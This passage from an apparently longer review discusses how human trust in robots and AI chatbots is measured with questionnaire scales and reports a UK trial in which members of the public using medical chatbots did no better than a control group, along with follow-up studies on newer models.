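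In the second study, 126 people completed all four questionnaires. Some read about the fire, while others read about a humanoid robot that promises not to disable the player's spaceship in a computer game, disables it anyway and apologizes. Among people who could choose "not applicable", those who read about the fire marked 19.4% of the sincerity and ethics items as not applicable to robots in general, compared with 4.0% for those who read about the game. A story about one robot shouldn't change what applies to all robots, so people's ideas about robots are probably not very settled. The stories differed in both the robot and the situation, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The exact rates are also uncertain, because the same fire story produced a rate of 34.3% in the first study and 19.4% in the second, perhaps by chance or because people in the first study had to explain each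 answer.

The extra options did not significantly change the overall scores. On the sincerity and ethics items, the fire robot averaged 4.03 out of 7 whether or not people could choose "not applicable". The study had just over 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a difference of about 0.4 points, but there was no sign of a large bias.

The meaning of the scores is less clear. A 4 on this scale means "neither disagree nor agree", and people chose it more often for the items that others had marked as not applicable. An average of 4.03 could therefore come from people who trusted the robot moderately or from people who did not know what a principled robot would be. On the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, people gave more ratings of 0% to the doubtful items. People's explanations in the first study also showed that they understood the same word differently. Some rated the robot as honest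 because it cannot lie, while others gave low ratings because it has no feelings.

Chita-Tegmark and colleagues advise against deleting these items, because an item that seems absurd for one robot may suit another. They recommend a scale running from "dishonest" to "honest", with separate boxes for "not applicable" and "not enough information". This is an easy improvement, though people's averages will then come from different sets of items.

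### From a list of words to a scale

Researchers start a scale by collecting many possible items. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes choosing 62 words and phrases from earlier research and a thesaurus. Participants judged whether each was closer to trusting an agent's abilities or to trusting it not to put them at risk. The ratings fell into four groups instead of the expected two, and the first version of the scale had four items for each group. Later, 92 people sorted 41 terms into two to six unlabeled groups and then named the groups. The names they used most often matched the original four dimensions plus benevolence, so the second version has 20 items, four for each of five dimensions.

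Researchers then have people rate an actual agent and use factor analysis to find items whose ratings rise and fall together. For example, if people who call a robot reliable also tend to call it consistent, but are no more likely than others to call it kind, the analysis will put "reliable" and "consistent" under one factor (an unobserved variable that would explain the correlation) and "kind" under another. Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to find a grouping and confirmatory factor analysis to test whether it fits, ideally with new participants. They usually drop items that fit no factor or fit two equally well.

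People sorted the MDMT's words into five groups, but their ratings of particular agents typically form only two factors, performance and morality. Malle and Ullman suggest that people may distinguish more kinds of trust in principle than they do when they judge a particular robot.

### Reliability

A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results. Researchers most often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the different items:

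α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. Suppose a scale has three items, each with a variance of 2, and each pair has a covariance of 1, which means a correlation of 0.5. The item variances add up to 6. The variance of the total score also includes each covariance twice, so it is 6 + 2 × 3 × 1 = 12, and

α = 3/2 × (1 − 6/12) = 0.75

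If the items were unrelated, the total would have a variance of 6 and alpha would be zero. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) recommends an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one. It also recommends an upper limit of 0.95, or even 0.9, because a very high alpha suggests that the items repeat one another.

Alpha rises as a scale gets longer. Twelve items with the same correlations as the three above would have an alpha of 0.92, although the individual questions are no better. A long scale can have a high alpha when it measures two unrelated things. Suppose six items about competence correlate with one another at 0.6, six items about kindness do the same, and the two groups don't correlate at all. Alpha for the 12 items together is 0.82, which is high enough for an established scale, but their average mixes competence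 with kindness.

A scale can also measure one thing very consistently but have the wrong name. If people rate whether a chatbot "writes clearly", "expresses itself well" and "is easy to read", their answers will probably agree closely. Cronbach's alpha would be just as high if a researcher called the result a trust score, because it is calculated only from the answers.

### Validity

Researchers can check whether a trust scale measures trust by comparing its scores with measures of related things. If they correlate, the scale has convergent validity. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the most widely used scale, by Jian and colleagues, with people who had read short stories about AI systems. They expected higher scores from people who generally trust machines and from people who generally trust other people. People who trust machines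 tended to score higher, although not for every system. Trust in other people was only weakly related to the scores. The scale may be imperfect, or the theory that people who trust others also trust AI may be wrong.

Discriminant validity requires that scores for different things don't correlate too strongly. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an 11-item scale covering an AI's benevolence, integrity and competence. Benevolence and integrity correlated at .966, so the researchers combined them. The two remaining subscales had alphas of .94 and .95, which would not have revealed the overlap.

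A scale has predictive validity if its scores predict what people later do. McGrath and colleagues found that trust scores, together with a few other variables, explained at least 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the systems. This is limited evidence of predictive validity, because people rated "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" in the same sitting, and the two statements are nearly the same. McGrath and colleagues point out that people don't always act on their intentions, and want future studies to measure behavior.

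### Three scales compared

The best-known scales differ in what people judge. Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI includes the item "communicate with people", on which a dependable robot that never speaks should get a low percentage. This lowers its trust score even if everyone would depend on it. The MDMT has only adjectives and short phrases that describe the robot, while Jian's scale has both descriptions of the system and statements of the respondent's own attitude, such as being wary of it.

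The HRI Scale Database, a website that rates questionnaires against 13 criteria for developing and reporting a scale, gives trust questionnaires mixed reviews. Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI scores 31%. The paper that introduced it doesn't define trust, reports neither reliability nor a test of the factor structure, and identifies only 11 of the short version's 14 items. The first version of the Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) scores 62%, while the second version, which the database recommends using instead, scores only 23%. Much of the information about the second version is in Ullman's dissertation and not in the paper under review, so the percentages partly reflect how well a single paper documents a scale.

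| | Jian and colleagues (2000) | Schaefer (2016) | Malle and Ullman's MDMT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 12, rated from 1 to 7 | 40, or 14 in the short version, rated from 0% to 100% | 16 in version 1, 20 in version 2, with a "does not fit" option |
| Example | "The system is deceptive" | How often the robot will "malfunction" | "Sincere" |
| Origin | Groups of words that people link to trust in machines | Earlier research and existing scales | Words that people sorted into kinds of trust |
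| Validation record | Reliable and responsive to large differences, but probably two factors instead of one | A test of validity, but no reported reliability or factor test | Reliable, but the subscales often correlate above .5 |

*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) raises a more basic objection to Schaefer's scale and the MDMT: a scale that works with descriptions of robots may not work when people meet a robot, or even a simulated one. In the MDMT's validation, people read a sentence about a robot's behavior, rated the robot, and rated it again after getting new information. The same objection applies to McGrath's stories. It would matter less if researchers had since checked the scales in many real interactions.

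### A test with chatbots and cars

Researchers often adapt Jian's scale to AI by replacing the word "system" with "AI". *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested this version with 1,485 people. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot made mistakes such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

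Scharowski and colleagues found that people's answers didn't fit Jian and colleagues' assumption that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension. The error in reproducing the correlations between items, measured by RMSEA, was .157, while a good fit needs a value below .06. Separating trust from distrust and removing two items, including "I am familiar with the AI", reduced the error only to .110. The six remaining trust items were nevertheless highly consistent with each other, with an alpha of .96. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that the scale accurately measures something that may not be trust. A newer eight-item scale for AI, by Hoffman and colleagues, fit a single factor much better.

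Trust and distrust could be separate attitudes. In one of the paper's examples, someone trusts a chatbot to write poems but always checks its scientific references. A single score would place this person in the middle, along with someone who has never used a chatbot and has no opinion. However, the distrust items are also the negatively worded ones. McGrath and colleagues, who also found two factors, note that the wording alone could have produced the second factor, but they still consider the scale fit for measuring trust. Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against combining all the items into one score. It would be better to report two averages, since readers can combine them later but can't separate a single published total.

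Both scales clearly distinguished the good systems from the bad ones. On the trust items from Jian's scale, the working chatbot averaged 4.53 out of 7 and the failing one 1.78, a difference of

d = (4.53 − 1.78) / 1.30 ≈ 2.1

This is an easy test because anyone can see that a chatbot is wrong about the size of 50. Two current language models usually differ much less in accuracy, often on questions that users can't check. The study doesn't show that either scale would detect such a difference or give the more accurate model the higher score.

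### One question or twelve

*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022) compared Jian's scale, the MDMT and a single question about trust in a study of COVID-19 triage. All three were about equally sensitive to changes in trust, which makes the single question useful for experiments in public places, where few people will stop to answer 20 questions. The researchers limit their claim of similar sensitivity to situations with distinct breaks in trust, and a single question may be worse at detecting gradual changes.

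A single question about trust can also give a different result from a questionnaire. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people who believed their partner was human gave higher trust ratings during the task (3.66) than people who believed it was a robot (3.30). On the MDMT, the robot scored higher, at 3.87 compared with 3.31 for the human. Each group had only 33 or 34 people, and neither difference would be significant in a simple test, so the reversal could be chance. But people may well answer a question about trust in general differently from the MDMT's list of trustworthy qualities.

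McGrath and colleagues offer a compromise with three items from Jian's scale: being confident in the AI assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In two experiments, the short version separated good assistants from bad ones at least as well as all 12 items did (d = 2.1 and 1.9, compared with 1.6 and 1.8 for the full scale). Its alpha was .97, which for three items means that the average pair correlates at about .92, so people are in effect answering the same question three times. The short version is fine for tracking overall trust during a task, but it can't show whether people doubt an assistant's competence or its honesty.

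Researchers also shorten scales in their own ways. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) took three of Jian's items and had people rate them from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 7. Such changes make it hard to compare scores, even between studies that cite the same scale.

### Scales written for language models

Some researchers think the older scales leave out what is distinctive about chatbots, which can hold a conversation and seem to care. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues developed a scale called TILLMI in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025). They first tried eight draft items on respondents simulated by GPT-4, then surveyed 1,000 people in the US, 521 of whom had used a language model. The final scale has six items in two groups, which they named closeness and reliance.

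The case for two factors is weak, because they correlated at .94. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) later gave the eight original items to 701 Italians who had heard of language models. They removed one item and found that a single factor best described the remaining seven. This doesn't prove that the original structure was wrong, because the language, country and set of items all differed from the original study. Still, researchers have little reason to report closeness and reliance separately.

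Some of the items are odd measures of trust. Item 7 in the original list, which was removed, reads "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". De Duro and colleagues count agreement with it as a sign of trust, but a careful user who checks everything would also agree. Another item is about spending plenty of time improving one's prompts, which people may do because they don't trust the model to understand them. During development, the researchers dropped the item about whether models work precisely and without hallucinations (made-up information) because it did not belong clearly to either factor. The final six-item scale therefore has no direct question about accuracy.

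Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, used much larger samples, developing their scale with 1,546 people in China and the US and testing it with another 1,426. They reduced 72 items to 22 in four groups: affective trust, competence, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. This structure also fit the second sample, and no two groups correlated as strongly as TILLMI's two factors. But respondents rate statements such as "AI is my close friend" and "My needs and desires are very important to AI". Someone who thinks software can't be a friend will probably disagree and score lower, even if they believe every answer it gives them.

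Part of Sun and colleagues' evidence for the scale's validity is that its scores correlate with how often people said they used AI (.44) and how addicted to it they felt (.38). This suggests that the scale captures an attitude connected with use, but it doesn't show whether the people who scored highest had good reason to trust the AI. Other new scales measure dependence on AI directly. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, recommends keeping trust, reliance and dependence separate, and points out that a high or low trust score alone can't establish good judgment.

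### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, such as how often a chatbot is right and whether it admits when it doesn't know. Users can't observe this directly, so they form an impression of it, which researchers call perceived trustworthiness. That impression may lead to trust, an attitude of willingness to depend on the machine when something could go wrong. Reliance is acting on what the machine says. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers often confuse trust with the impressions that precede it and the behavior that follows. Malle and Ullman describe their Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) as a measure of perceived trustworthiness, despite its name.

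People can rely on a machine that they don't trust, as some participants in the virtual maze did when they followed a robot because they had no better guide. Reliance can also change while trust ratings stay the same. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, participants gave an answer, received advice from an automated system and then answered again. The advice became more reliable over time for one group and less reliable for the other. People depended on it more as it improved and less as it got worse, but their trust ratings did not change. A researcher with only the ratings might have concluded that nobody noticed. An earlier study found that trust changed with reliability, and the researchers suggest that answering before seeing the advice may have affected how people viewed it.

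Trust scores may also change when a chatbot's influence does not. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their scores on the second version of the MDMT, by d = 0.18 for moral trust and 0.11 for performance trust. It did not significantly change how much they thought they were in the right (d = −0.08) or how willing they were to repair the relationship (d = 0.06).

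Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot without reducing its influence. They are right that a drop in trust doesn't prove that people are safer. But the effect on performance trust was barely larger than the effect on people's sense of being in the right, and only the first was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the two effects differ. It is safer to conclude that the warning had little effect on any of the measures, with the smallest effect on willingness to repair the relationship.

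### When the less accurate chatbot wins

Suppose a company compares two chatbots that answer tax questions. Chatbot A writes fluently and always sounds sure, while chatbot B writes plainly and says when it is uncertain. Each participant reads 20 answers from one chatbot and then completes a trust scale. In this invented example, A scores 5.4 out of 7 for trust and gets 14 answers right, while B scores 4.6 and gets 17 right. If the company chose by trust score, it would give its customers the less accurate chatbot. Something similar could easily happen in practice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users question chatbots' answers, cites evidence that citations can make people trust an answer more even when the support is weak.

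The company would learn much more if it also asked people, after each answer, how likely that answer is to be right, and then compared their estimates with the answer key.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average trust score, out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Correct answers | 14 of 20 (70%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Average confidence in correct answers | 85% | 80% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 75% | 40% |
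| Average confidence in all answers | 82% | 74% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | +12 points | −11 points |

Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the machine is. People trusted A 12 percentage points too much and B 11 points too little. The two differed more in the ratings of individual answers. People were 40 points less confident in B's wrong answers than in its correct ones, but for A the gap was only 10 points. If people acted on every answer they thought at least 60% likely to be right, and their confidence in each answer was close to these averages, they would act on all six of A's wrong answers and none of B's three.

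The company needs to know the difference in people's confidence between correct and wrong answers, as well as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If people were 70% confident in every one of A's answers, their average confidence would match its accuracy, but they couldn't tell which six were wrong.

A benchmark could supply the questions and the answer key, though the company should choose questions that its customers would ask and couldn't already answer. The company would still need enough people, because one person's 20 ratings resemble one another. Asking for a rating after every answer may make people more skeptical than they would be at home. The company could check this by having some participants rate their trust only at the end and comparing their scores with everyone else's.

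### When perception is the question

Trust scales are still useful because trust is an attitude, and the most direct way to learn about someone's attitude is to ask. Scharowski and colleagues go further and argue that a study that measures only reliance doesn't measure trust at all. Kohn and colleagues add that trust ratings can help explain behavior. Two people may both follow a chatbot's advice, one because they believe it and the other because they have no time to look elsewhere, and a researcher who recorded only what they did couldn't tell the difference.

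Suppose a city council wants residents to use a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefits. Even if the chatbot is very accurate, it can't help residents who refuse to try it. A survey with a good trust scale could reveal that problem, but accuracy tests can't, nor can a study of reliance among people who have already agreed to take part. The MDMT might also suggest why residents refuse, since Malle and Ullman report that its subscales respond to different kinds of information, with benevolence ratings changing most when people learn whether an agent is kind. If residents rate the chatbot as competent but not candid, making its answers more accurate probably won't persuade them to use it.

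## A medical-advice trial that benchmark scores did not predict

A council or health service choosing a chatbot needs to know whether people make better decisions with it, as well as how accurate it is and whether people will use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. The models did well at naming possible illnesses when the researchers gave them written medical cases directly, but people who used the same models on the same cases did no better than people who looked for answers in their usual way.

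### Ten cases and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten cases, each about someone at home with symptoms who has to decide whether to get help. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The conditions range from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. The doctors revised each case until they agreed on the best of five actions: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case's symptoms.

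Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose one of the five actions and named the conditions they had considered. Each did one or two cases for £2.25. The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers registered their plan in advance and collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the cases and questions directly to each model, 60 times per case.

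| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition came up in a conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

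People with a chatbot were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if chatbot users succeeded about a third of the time, the control group did about 47% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right action. Overall, 43% of responses gave the right action, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

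On a web page about the trial, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off not using chatbots. That is true for identifying medical conditions, but the chatbots made no measurable difference to what people decided to do, which matters more to a patient.

The contrast between 95% and 35% also probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, while a model asked to name every relevant condition may well have listed more and so had more chances of a match. The question about actions is a fairer comparison because participants and models both had to pick one option. The models alone averaged 56.3% on it, so a person who followed their advice exactly would still have chosen wrongly in more than 40% of cases. That average was about 13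 points higher than the participants' score, though the difference for Llama 3 was not statistically significant (p = .118).

People who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots for medical questions, although their answers were no better. A company that only surveyed its users would have concluded that the chatbot was helping them.

### Where the information was lost

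Users often left out symptoms the chatbot needed to identify a condition, and they often ignored correct suggestions. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full text of a case, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. In about half or more of the conversations where a relevant condition came up, users left it out of their answers.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, and nine never did. For example, one user given the gallstones case didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked, since patients often don't know which details matter.

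The chatbots could also respond very differently to similar messages. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the chatbot correctly told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. A sudden onset is an important sign of bleeding around the brain, so it should affect the answer. But the symptoms both people described can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list, so the advice to lie down was dangerous even without a sudden onset. In another conversation, the model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. One chatbot recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line, although the participants were in the UK.

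Users also had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions, and they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers. One user explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others were more careful. In a kidney-stone case, the user corrected Llama 3 when it misinterpreted the symptoms, and reached the right conclusion.

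These counts give only rough estimates because the sample has just 30 conversations. The first message was incomplete in 16 of them (53%), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 72%.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

The researchers used two tests to see whether they could have predicted these results without recruiting anyone. One test used 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in the ten cases, taken from MedQA, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%. In 56 of 60 comparisons, the models scored higher on the exam questions than people using the same model did on the matching case.

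That difference isn't surprising, since an exam question supplies the facts and the possible answers. Readers could correct for a constant 40-point gap, but the exam scores also gave little indication of which cases people would find hard. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

In the other test, GPT-4o played the patient. The team gave it a case, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three chatbots in ordinary language before answering the same questions as the human participants. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both more often than the human participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did,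 whereas real people given the same case and model disagreed.

A case that was 10 points easier for simulated patients was only about 2 to 3 points easier for people when they chose an action, and no easier when they named a condition. If simulated patients had been good stand-ins, it would have been about 10 points easier for people on both tasks.

These estimates are rough because each model had only ten cases. A correlation across ten cases must reach about 0.63 to be significant, so a moderately useful benchmark could have looked useless. Some sets of exam questions were also small, with only six on tinnitus. The team added the tests without human participants after registering its plan. The evidence is enough to reject these two tests as substitutes for people in this trial, but a better simulation might predict more.

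### The argument for human interaction evaluations

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues argued for this kind of trial in *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (2024), a few months before Bean's team began collecting data. They define a human interaction evaluation as an assessment of how a person uses a model, what results from that use, or both, so paying people to grade a model's replies doesn't count.

The medical trial supports the claim that a model's performance alone is a poor guide to how well people do with it. Even the models' ranking changed. When the models worked alone, Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions and Command R+ the worst. In conversations, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but a health service that picked the model with the best score on the written cases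 would have had little reason to expect the best results from patients.

Ibrahim and colleagues also argue that watching people use a model can show why it fails, and so help researchers design better benchmarks. For example, the transcripts suggest an inexpensive test that gives a model an incomplete first message, such as "my stomach hurts after meals", and awards points for asking about the missing details. MedQA can't test this because its questions already contain the details. Researchers would still need a trial to check whether models that score higher on the new test give users better results.

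The trial gives weaker support to another premise, that findings from real users are more likely to hold outside the study. Its participants resembled the UK's adult population, but none of them had the symptoms they were asking about. A study with human users can be more realistic than a benchmark and still differ greatly from ordinary use.

The case for these evaluations also depends on the difference between what a model writes and how it affects people, since readers may reject a falsehood or ignore a correct answer. Someone who graded only the chatbot's replies in the kidney-stone conversation would have recorded a mistake and might have missed that the user recovered from it. The trial measured what people decided, which is closer to the effect on a patient, but no one acted on those decisions by going to hospital or staying at home.

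Ibrahim and colleagues think that such studies can also help predict effects on society when researchers combine them with other information. For example, a health service might worry that cautious chatbots will send too many people to emergency departments. In the trial, chatbot users did not rate the cases as significantly more urgent than the control group did. This is mildly reassuring, but chatbots could still increase visits by prompting people to ask about symptoms they would otherwise have ignored.

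Researchers have since extended the argument to harms that build up over many conversations, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The medical trial can't test this because people took part only once. But it is relevant to a related complaint, that many tests assume a single typical user. The simulated patients were all the same model with the same instructions, and they gave nearly unanimous answers, which shows that such a test can miss differences between real users.

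Requiring developers to run user trials before releasing a model, as Bean and colleagues recommend for healthcare, would make sense only if the benefits justified the cost and delay. This evidence does not prove that they do. But paying the 1,298 participants cost only about £2,900, and data collection took under eight weeks. Even with the added cost of doctors, researchers and software, a large AI company could easily afford a trial like this before a major release. The results appeared in a journal almost 16 months after data collection ended, but a company testing its own model could avoid that delay.

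Any such trial needs a control group. Without one, the 43% success rate would have looked like evidence that chatbots mislead people, even though people using other sources did about equally badly. In a review of 21 earlier evaluations, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the more recent ones tended to include a comparison with people working without the model or with existing technology.

### Why ten cases are too few

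The trial had a large sample of people but a small sample of medical problems. A result for ten cases can be very precise and still be a poor estimate of how people would do with other symptoms, because some cases are much harder than others. If researchers drew the cases at random from some larger set, the margin of error for average accuracy across the whole set would be roughly

1.96 × √(s²/k + p(1 − p)/n)

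Here k is the number of cases, s is the standard deviation of accuracy between cases, p is average accuracy and n is the number of responses. Suppose p is 43% and s is 20 percentage points, which is plausible since accuracy was below 20% on some cases.

| Cases | Responses | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 600 | ±13 points |
| 10 | 6,000 | ±12 points |
| 40 | 600 | ±7 points |
| 100 | 600 | ±6 points |

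Recruiting ten times as many people would hardly reduce the uncertainty, but using four times as many cases would nearly halve it, even with only 15 responses per case. For the same reason, in studies where a hidden operator controls the robot, adding more users per operator soon stops helping.

The simulated patients are an extreme example. Their published margin of error, about 6 points, treats all 300 conversations as independent. But the ten conversations about each case with each model nearly always had the same result, so together they gave little more information than one. With 30 independent conversations, the margin would be about 18 points. Even that is too small, because the 30 combinations of case and model covered only ten cases.

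Comparisons between the human groups are safer because every group worked on the same ten cases, so the cases' overall difficulty cancels out. But chatbots may help with some conditions and mislead people about others. If so, ten different cases could produce a result more favorable to the chatbots, and adding participants would only make the estimate for the original ten more precise.

The ten cases were also not a random sample. The doctors chose common conditions that people could describe without medical vocabulary, and they removed any doubt about the right action, although real symptoms are often ambiguous. The average also gave a brain hemorrhage the same weight as a cold, although colds are far more common. Researchers who want to know how chatbots affect ordinary users could sample from the symptoms people ask about. To study emergencies, they would need to include more of them than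 a random sample would contain and report those results separately.

Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI evaluation at Stanford, also objected in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. The results could understate how well chatbots help real patients, because someone who is actually ill has more reason to keep asking and can say exactly where it hurts, or overstate it, because participants had a clear written list of symptoms and weren't frightened. The researchers used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, which was sensible for a first trial of chatbots that turned out to give some dangerous advice.

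### Newer models

All three models were old by the time the trial was published. The Star reports that OpenAI had phased out the model it supplied, and that a spokesperson cited internal data showing that newer models make far fewer common mistakes on health questions. That data is relevant but doesn't show that users would do better with the newer models. The tested models could already name a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had all the facts, so most of the room for improvement was in getting the facts from users and explaining the answer to them.

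No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models. The closest large study is probably *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which studied 13,917 Fitbit users in the US who had symptoms of their own. It randomly assigned people to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The others asked follow-up questions, either a doctor's standard questions or ones the model chose.

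The researchers counted a case as correct if the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses included the one the person later reported getting from a clinician. The versions that asked a doctor's standard questions were right 77.5% of the time, and those that chose their own questions 72.1%. On average, the interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. This partly answers Goh's objection, because people describing their own symptoms also seem to leave out useful information unless the chatbot asks for it. It also suggests a fairly easy improvement, since developers can instruct an existing model to ask more questions.

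But the study doesn't show whether users understood or followed what the chatbot told them, and many of Bean's participants went wrong there. It also had no group without a chatbot. Only 1,228 people reported a diagnosis, and clinicians evaluated 517 of their conversations. The chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors might have done better if they had asked their own questions. The version that let users lead ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so these results are also becoming outdated.

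For newer models, tests without human users are easier to find, but their results depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health chatbot, launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions. The model had to choose one of four levels of urgency. In 52% of emergencies, it chose a level that was too low.

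Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six leading models. In the four cases behind the emergency figure, the models chose too low a level 17% of the time with the original instructions. The rate was 50% when the messages were written as a patient might write them and the models replied in free text, but 21% when the models got those same messages and had to pick a letter. All the free-text failures were advice to get care the same day, which counted as less urgent than going to an emergency department. In 60% of these failures, the model also told the patient to seek more urgent help if certain signs appeared.

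Whether advice like that is good depends on whether the patient checks for the signs and acts on them, which a test that scores a single reply can't measure. The format problem also affects the medical trial's comparison between models and people. The models had to choose one of five actions in the direct test but could give qualified advice in conversation, which may explain some of the difference between their scores and the participants'.

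Other 2026 studies leave the same gap. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found GPT-5.5 the best of three models at answering questions about breathing problems, though all three made major safety errors. It did not test what patients would do with the answers. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Rittner, Wulczyn and colleagues had a Google system interview real patients before urgent-care appointments. The patients were satisfied, and the safety supervisors watching the conversations never had to stop one, but there was no comparison group. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) had three randomized groups, but everyone used an AI agent, and they used it to prepare for an appointment, not to decide whether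 to make one.

The gap between how well models do alone and how well people do with them has probably shrunk since 2024, if only because the trial and later work suggested simple fixes, but nobody has measured by how much. Repeating the trial would be relatively easy because Bean's team has released its cases and data. But the cases have been public for some time, so newer models may have been trained on them. A good repeat would use the old cases for comparison and a larger set of new ones to check that any improvement is real.

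### A diagnostic system with no lay user

In October 2026, Microsoft announced MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to act as a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and working toward a diagnosis step by step. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

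These results don't conflict with the medical-advice trial. Microsoft tested whether a system can diagnose a simulated case when it chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order. Bean's team tested whether members of the public can make a good decision at home with a chatbot's help. Microsoft's system could order scans, which lay users can't do, and it did not have to work out what a worried person had forgotten to mention or persuade anyone to go to hospital.

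The physicians are also a different comparison group from people searching the web at home. They were generalists working on cases that would often go to specialists, so the 36% doesn't measure the best that human medicine can do. The result is still relevant to patients, because MAI-DxO was good at gathering information step by step and the chatbots in the 2024 trial often failed by gathering too little. Breda's results suggest that a system that asks better questions could recover some of the symptoms users leave out. Users might still misunderstand the answer or choose the wrong suggestion from a list.

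EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the simulation did not establish whether patients would be healthier, and that a hospital study is planned. If doctors in that study enter the findings and make the decisions, the results will be good evidence about AI as a tool for doctors, but they won't show how patients would do using the system on their own.

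## Sixteen programmers and other small trials of AI help

The medical-advice trial could recruit almost any adult in the UK for a small payment. Experienced programmers and scientists are scarcer and cost much more to recruit, so studies of whether AI helps them are usually small. These are called uplift studies because they compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system, and one of the best known had 16 participants.

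### A coin flip for every task

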